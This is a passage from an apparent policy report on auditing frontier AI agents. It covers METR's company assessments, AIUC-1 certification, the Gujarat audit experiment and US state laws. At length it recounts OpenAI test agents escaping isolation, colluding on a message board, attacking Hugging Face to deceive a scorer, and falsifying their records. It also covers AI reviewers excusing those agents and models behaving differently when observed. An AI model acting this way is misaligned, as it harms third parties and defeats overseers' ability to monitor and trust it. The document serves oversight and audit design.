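All this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, which give a model more signs than usual that its environment is artificial. An agent that processes refunds may behave differently. AISI was also investigating its own incident, together with the model's developer, though it is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

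### Assessing companies instead of releases

Most evaluations examine one model shortly before its release, so they miss agents that a developer uses only internally, where they may have access to valuable code and computing power. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic that harm can come from agents with privileged access as well as from people who misuse public products.

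METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to cover this gap. It assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four.

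METR asked whether the agents had the means to run without human knowledge or permission, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

This design suits agents better than testing a single model, because METR also assessed monitoring and permissions. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a model, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. But METR assessed what could happen and did not search every transcript for incidents that had already occurred.

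The companies took part voluntarily and, until they approved the use of their private information, could withdraw without METR disclosing it. They could not veto the public report. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions.

### A certificate for agents

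A business that buys an agent can't commission a study like METR's, but it can ask for a certificate. AIUC-1 is a standard written for agents, launched in 2025 by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in it, covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

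Unlike ISO 42001, AIUC-1 requires tests of behaviour. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, requires outside experts to test at least every three months whether an agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says testers also look for invented answers, data leaks and obedience to hidden instructions. The company being audited fixes the weaknesses they find before it receives the certificate.

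An accredited firm audits the documents and controls once a year, while AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for instance, includes only the audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

He also advises them to check exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to certify. Documents alone may satisfy some controls that depend on judgement, particularly those on safety and social effects.

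AIUC has a commercial interest in the scheme at every stage. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. The incentive also does little to protect people whose losses the policy excludes.

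AIUC's investors have a stake in the market for agents too. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led a $15 million investment round in 2025, and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann took part. Anthropic's models power many of the agents that might seek a certificate. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026.

Quarterly tests improve on annual visits, but an agent can still change quickly between tests. If the retailer certifies its refund agent with the £200 limit in place and the engineer opens the unlimited account the day after a retest, the agent could use that account for almost three months before the next test.

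## What did the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack reveal about audits?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR had published an evaluation of one of the models involved two weeks earlier. OpenAI later allowed three outside researchers to study the records, and their report is the most detailed public account so far of what outsiders can learn about a large failure involving AI agents.

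### The attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had switched off safeguards that normally block them. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

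OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and then a way onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

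### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its AI-assisted security monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was a system of AI agents, but not whose it was. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

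| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July response did not realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff looked into an outage and found that someone had taken over the shared service | They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
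| About 13 July | Hugging Face found the intruder | It cut off the agents' access |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and went public the next day |

OpenAI had three chances to act before the attack. Each time, staff dealt with the immediate problem, and nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the signals. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

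OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run these monitors on the tests involved in the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

### What METR had tested in June

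METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day agents at OpenAI first gained administrator access to the shared service. METR measured the model's ability at software tasks. It did not focus on alignment because it considered ability the more important limit on how much catastrophic harm current models could do if they escaped control.

The events of July do not contradict METR's main conclusion about the model's ability at software and research tasks. But the attack depended on things the evaluation did not cover. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a different model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR also did not assess how well OpenAI isolated its test agents, or what large numbers of them might do together. It drew no conclusion about the evaluated model's skill at cyberattacks, which OpenAI rated "High" in its *GPT-5.6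 System Card* (2026).

METR did find warning signs, including the model's unusually high rate of cheating. The agents later attacked Hugging Face as part of an attempt to cheat. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring. The misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR credited this partly to OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the agents it used internally. But good monitoring of staff's coding agents is little evidence of how well OpenAI oversees agents in a cybersecurity test that nobody has connected to the monitors. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of inference an abstraction error.

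METR had cautioned that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems. An evaluator who relies on a company's own list of incidents can also miss those whose importance the company hasn't recognized. In June, OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the importance of what one of their teams had seen in late May, so they could not have explained it to anyone else.

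### Seven questions and no standard

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

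The investigation had most of the parts of an audit: a defined scope and period, evidence from records and interviews, and published findings for outside readers. But it lacked criteria, because all seven questions were about what happened rather than whether OpenAI met a standard. The investigators could therefore establish that agents concealed some of their actions, but not whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to prevent it.

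They still corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to trick it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

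If the agents had only wanted the answers, hiding them better might have been enough to prevent a repeat. It would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer.

### Checking that the records were complete

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and the extra days changed their findings.

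By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they tested how complete this set was. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and searched the set for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They found only three. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

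OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of another six. With one message in 100 unmatched, about 5 per cent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set, but this was much better than the result of the earlier check.

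The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained an action that differed from what the agent had done. All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity for technical reasons.

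The agents' reasoning suggests that they falsified records to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the false records could also mislead an auditor who depends on them. Comparing an agent's transcript with a record that the agent can't change is safer. For the refund agent, that record could be the bank's list of payments.

### AI agents as reviewers

Three people could not have read the evidence themselves. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all 1,300.

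The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read or use much of the final output.

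These AI reviewers were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they caught, and they expect other errors remain.

The AI reviewers also tended to side with the agents they reviewed. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, labeled to look like a harmless diagnostic. The AI reviewer did not clearly explain that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

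GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected any. Having a model from a different developer review the analysis would have been a useful check, though two models can still make the same mistakes.

Safeguards can also hinder such a review. OpenAI had to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters before the investigators could use the model properly. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the material, so it switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. An auditor who expects to examine a cyberattack should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

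### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. There are good security reasons for locking away such a model, but it meant that the investigators could not replay the attack under different conditions, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5. They had to infer the agents' motives mainly from what the agents had written.

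Several of the questions that matter most to an auditor were out of scope:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work
- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- what else the agents did to OpenAI's own systems, including from 13 to 19 July

During those last few days, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the public knows little about what happened next, because OpenAI's account is brief. OpenAI's report covers safeguards and fixes at length, but the outside investigators did not check it and had not seen it before publication.

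In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Forlini compares the two reports and notes that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe them only in general terms. OpenAI told each agent to exploit one particular weakness and warned that the agent would fail if it used another method.

### How independent was it?

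Critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could redact any non-public information. It could also decide whether to invite outsiders after the next incident. Some critics wanted outside investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as air-accident investigators.

The investigators disclosed most of these limits. They report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text, although it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigating such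 incidents.

The investigation was probably not just for show. The investigators found gaps in OpenAI's data, asked for more and got most of it, and they published a less flattering account of the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's first statement. But they needed OpenAI's agreement at each stage. A company with more to hide could have declined to invite them back after the second visit. If OpenAI had done that, their report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would have missed the falsified records.

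### Later disclosures

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Later that month it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Global News). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

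One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

The 19 cases are a poor measure of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave or whether they are worse than its rivals' agents. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. But the disclosures show why it mattered that the outside investigators could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Most of the 19 cases had already happened when the investigators arrived at OpenAI in late July.

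### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold."

The law sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they include death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion.

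A lower threshold would not have led OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack any sooner. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so its 15-day deadline would have been 4 August, but it went public on 21 July. A lower threshold could have helped in less prominent cases, such as the Medicare breach, where the people affected waited months to hear. But the 15 days start only when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't search its agents' records may never have anything to report.

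## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors?

Most AI auditors either work for the company they examine or need its permission. A paid auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and an unpaid one may lose access. The best evidence on how much this distorts audits comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor spent about a day there in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and sent the readings to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a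 row.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the rules for two years at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

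- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

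Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants under both sets of rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reported readings with a second team's measurements.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
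| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the repeats | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old rules, about 56 per cent of the repeat readings were within the limit, but auditors reported that about 85 per cent were. They concealed roughly two-thirds of the violations, often by reporting a figure that narrowly passed and so attracted little attention.

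The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better firms joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The size of this difference is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

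Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

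### Which features carry over to AI

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. If the plant still chose its auditor, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some checks. An assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

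| In Gujarat | A possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body draws the auditor from a list | Few auditors are qualified |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay a levy that funds all audits | Audits vary greatly in size |
| Unannounced repeat readings | A second team repeats part of the audit | The system may have changed since |
| Bonus for accuracy | Pay depends on agreement with the second team | Many findings are matters of judgement |

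Repeat checks would work best for numerical findings. If an auditor reports that the retailer's refund agent accepts 2 per cent of forged receipts, a second team can send the same receipts to the same version of the agent. The retailer would have to preserve that version and its settings and permissions.

A conclusion such as "the risk of catastrophe is low" is a matter of judgement, so a second team cannot check it by repeating a measurement. Even for narrower questions, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could therefore reward auditors for giving the conventional answer. It would be safer to pay them a fixed fee and have the second team check whether they did the work they described.

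Gujarat's plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, so the repeat visits were unannounced. AI models may also adjust to an examiner. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt describes an experiment by his non-profit laboratory, Transluce, that gave models the same tasks but varied who they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A team that repeats an audit of a customer-service agent should therefore pose as ordinary customers.

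Randomly assigning auditors each year would suit AI less well than it suited Gujarat, where the auditor's job took about three days. An auditor of a large AI developer may need weeks to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem in financial auditing and suggest that complex clients may need assignments longer than a year.

### Who pays AI auditors now

In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. In commercial AI assessment, clients also pay the certification bodies, testing firms and consultancies that assess them.

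Evidence from the credit-rating industry suggests that such fees affect judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and later assesses them, which gives the firm a reason not to find fault. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain how they manage conflicts, and have their work independently reviewed. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would probably gain business from such rules. I think the rules are still good, but they would let the client keep choosing the assessor.

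METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). But it has accepted free use of their models, including credits from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Those credits paid for analysis and gave METR no profit, but an outside group that had to buy its own credits might have read far fewer transcripts.

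Access puts more pressure on assessors than credits do, and METR's staff have acknowledged that the need to keep companies cooperative affected their drafting. A company can decline to invite back even an assessor that accepts no fee. In Gujarat, a plant under the new rules could not dismiss its auditor, so the auditor did not need to stay on good terms with it.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

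Illinois requires audits, California is setting up a system to approve auditors, and Virginia is studying how to license them. None of the three has adopted anything like the full set of Gujarat reforms.

The Illinois law's audit requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must hire an independent third party every year to examine whether they comply with the law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements. California's and New York's laws on such developers do not require an audit.

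The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (a text from before final passage), sets limits on this relationship:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety.
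- The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.
- The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on site and take no copies.

These rules prevent the developer from paying extra for a clean report, but not from hiring a less strict auditor the following year. An auditor who wants the next contract therefore has much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors did. The audit clause also doesn't specify whether fees for other work, such as consulting, count as a financial interest, and it doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit.

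Illinois officials could still question an audit, because the developer has to send them the report. But the engrossed version of the bill lets the developer redact that copy too, so officials might not see the evidence behind a doubtful conclusion. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

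Under California's SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified at hearings on both bills.

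A registry can keep out people with no relevant skills, and the threat of removal gives auditors something to lose. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that these safeguards aren't enough. Auditors there were already certified and could lose their certification, yet they falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. They changed their behaviour when clients could no longer choose them and somebody regularly repeated their measurements.

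Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process goes as planned, so Virginia could still include auditor assignment or repeat checks in its rules.

Cooley notes that the Illinois law already makes large developers pay assessments towards the cost of administering it. The state could put a similar charge into an audit fund and have an agency pay the auditors from it. Developers would still bear the cost, but no auditor would depend on pleasing a particular developer.

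### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page document:

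1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

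The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on dates with a White House task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
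|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

The auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to assess. This could be useful if the auditors can criticise the draft standards, but it could also leave them judging each company by rules it has just written for itself. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

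Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a large team with access to its staff and unreleased models, while another hired a small firm to read its policies for a week, and both would have kept their promise. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. They have the expertise, but auditors would then apply criteria that the audited companies wrote together.

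The accord's fourth layer could give the managers who run the safety controls less power over the person who assesses them, if the board committee hires the auditor and receives the report directly. But the committee would still represent the company, whose interests may conflict with the public's.

### Staff who talk to auditors

No matter how auditors are paid, much of what they learn depends on what employees are willing to tell them. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

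A dispute at OpenAI shows that this access can be contentious. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

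The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

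The public evidence doesn't settle which of these accounts is right. A company needs rules on sensitive information, and an employee can break them while talking to a legitimate auditor. But employees who don't know what they may disclose will probably tell an auditor less, whether or not these dismissals were justified. A company could reduce the problem by agreeing with the auditor in advance which staff may discuss which subjects, and telling those staff in writing.

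The Illinois law protects whistleblowers, but an engineer who answers an auditor's routine question may not think of this as whistleblowing. Assigning an auditor whom the company can't dismiss wouldn't solve this problem, because the company could still dismiss the people who talk to the auditor.

### The case against assigning auditors

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough experts. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research took about 140 working days for one question. Doing the same at all six companies that signed the accord would take about 840 working days, or nearly four years of one person's work. A public body that had to draw auditors at random from a long list might assign a team that couldn't understand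 the evidence.

A shorter list and better pay would both help. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it could use, partly because it paid more. But those auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Higher fees can attract AI researchers from other jobs fairly quickly, but training new ones takes time.

The people who know most about frontier models often come from the companies that build them. Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials defend this overlap, saying that the field has always been small and that people from these companies are well suited to evaluating models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These companies would have the expertise, but they would be reluctant to show their secrets to rivals, and each could gain from a bad report about the other.

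Companies also want a say in who audits them for security reasons, because an assigned auditor with poor security might expose their model weights or unreleased research. The public body could address this risk by checking each auditor's security before adding it to the list, and by letting companies object to an auditor for specific, documented reasons.

Assigning auditors also requires trusting whoever does the assigning. An administration could fill the list with allies or leave out groups whose views it dislikes. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluation groups as too close to the leading companies. A lottery limits this power because officials can't assign a friendly auditor to a particular company. In Gujarat, the researchers ran the draw, not the regulator. But a lottery drawn from a biased list would still be unfair, so the criteria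 for joining the list would have to be public and rejected applicants would need a way to appeal.

Critics have also criticized evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. Curi adds that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

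These ties could bias an audit in either direction. An evaluator who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe might be too ready to see danger, while one with friends or family at the company might be too forgiving. Excluding everyone with either kind of tie would leave very few experts. It would be better to disclose the ties and have a second team with different ones repeat the most important parts of the work. This could catch either kind of bias, as long as the teams don't share blind spots.

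Some people object less to assigning auditors than to placing them inside a company for long periods. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk beside the staff is likely to lead to "cultural capture." Chiodo describes auditors who go to the Friday drinks, make friends and then find it hard to criticise them. Rotating auditors every few years would reduce this risk, unlike paying them centrally, but each new team would have to spend its first weeks learning what the previous one knew.

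## What happens after the audit is finished?

Even an auditor whom the company can't dismiss usually can't force it to fix anything. An outside evaluator of a frontier model can publish a finding or send it to the developer, but the developer decides what to do about it. Even if the developer fixes the fault, its next update may make the audit out of date.

### How often developers respond in public

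Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers act on what outsiders find. Their report, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings in steps:

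| Step | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer, on a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks recognise | 211 |
| Significant risk, by criteria set in advance | 179 |
| No specific and proportionate public response by the company | 154 |

A measure counted as a response only if it was specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14 per cent) received such a response. Choosing hazards from the developers' own frameworks was sensible, because a developer can't easily dismiss a risk that it has promised to manage.

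The 86 per cent figure describes the public record, and developers may have done more than they disclosed. If they had fixed all 179 problems but credited an outsider for only one fix in seven, the figure would have been the same. Developers may say little because a detailed description of a new filter can help attackers, or because a fix may arrive in a later model along with hundreds of other changes. AISI describes evaluators as constructive partners to developers, and advice they give privately before a release may leave no public record.

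The public record also omits some bad news. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer withdraw from an assessment, can keep adverse findings from the public and leave only a statement that a review took place. Other flaws never reach a report. According to the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, people who find a flaw in an AI system tend to tell nobody, email one company or post about it on social media. Software security is better organised, and Google alone paid $12 million in one year to researchers who found problems in its software.

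Developers have therefore probably ignored fewer than 86 per cent of the significant findings in the sample, but outsiders can't tell how many fewer. This uncertainty is itself a problem for a business choosing a model, because it can't distinguish faults the developer quietly fixed from those that remain.

The Belfer Center researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

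### When naming companies worked

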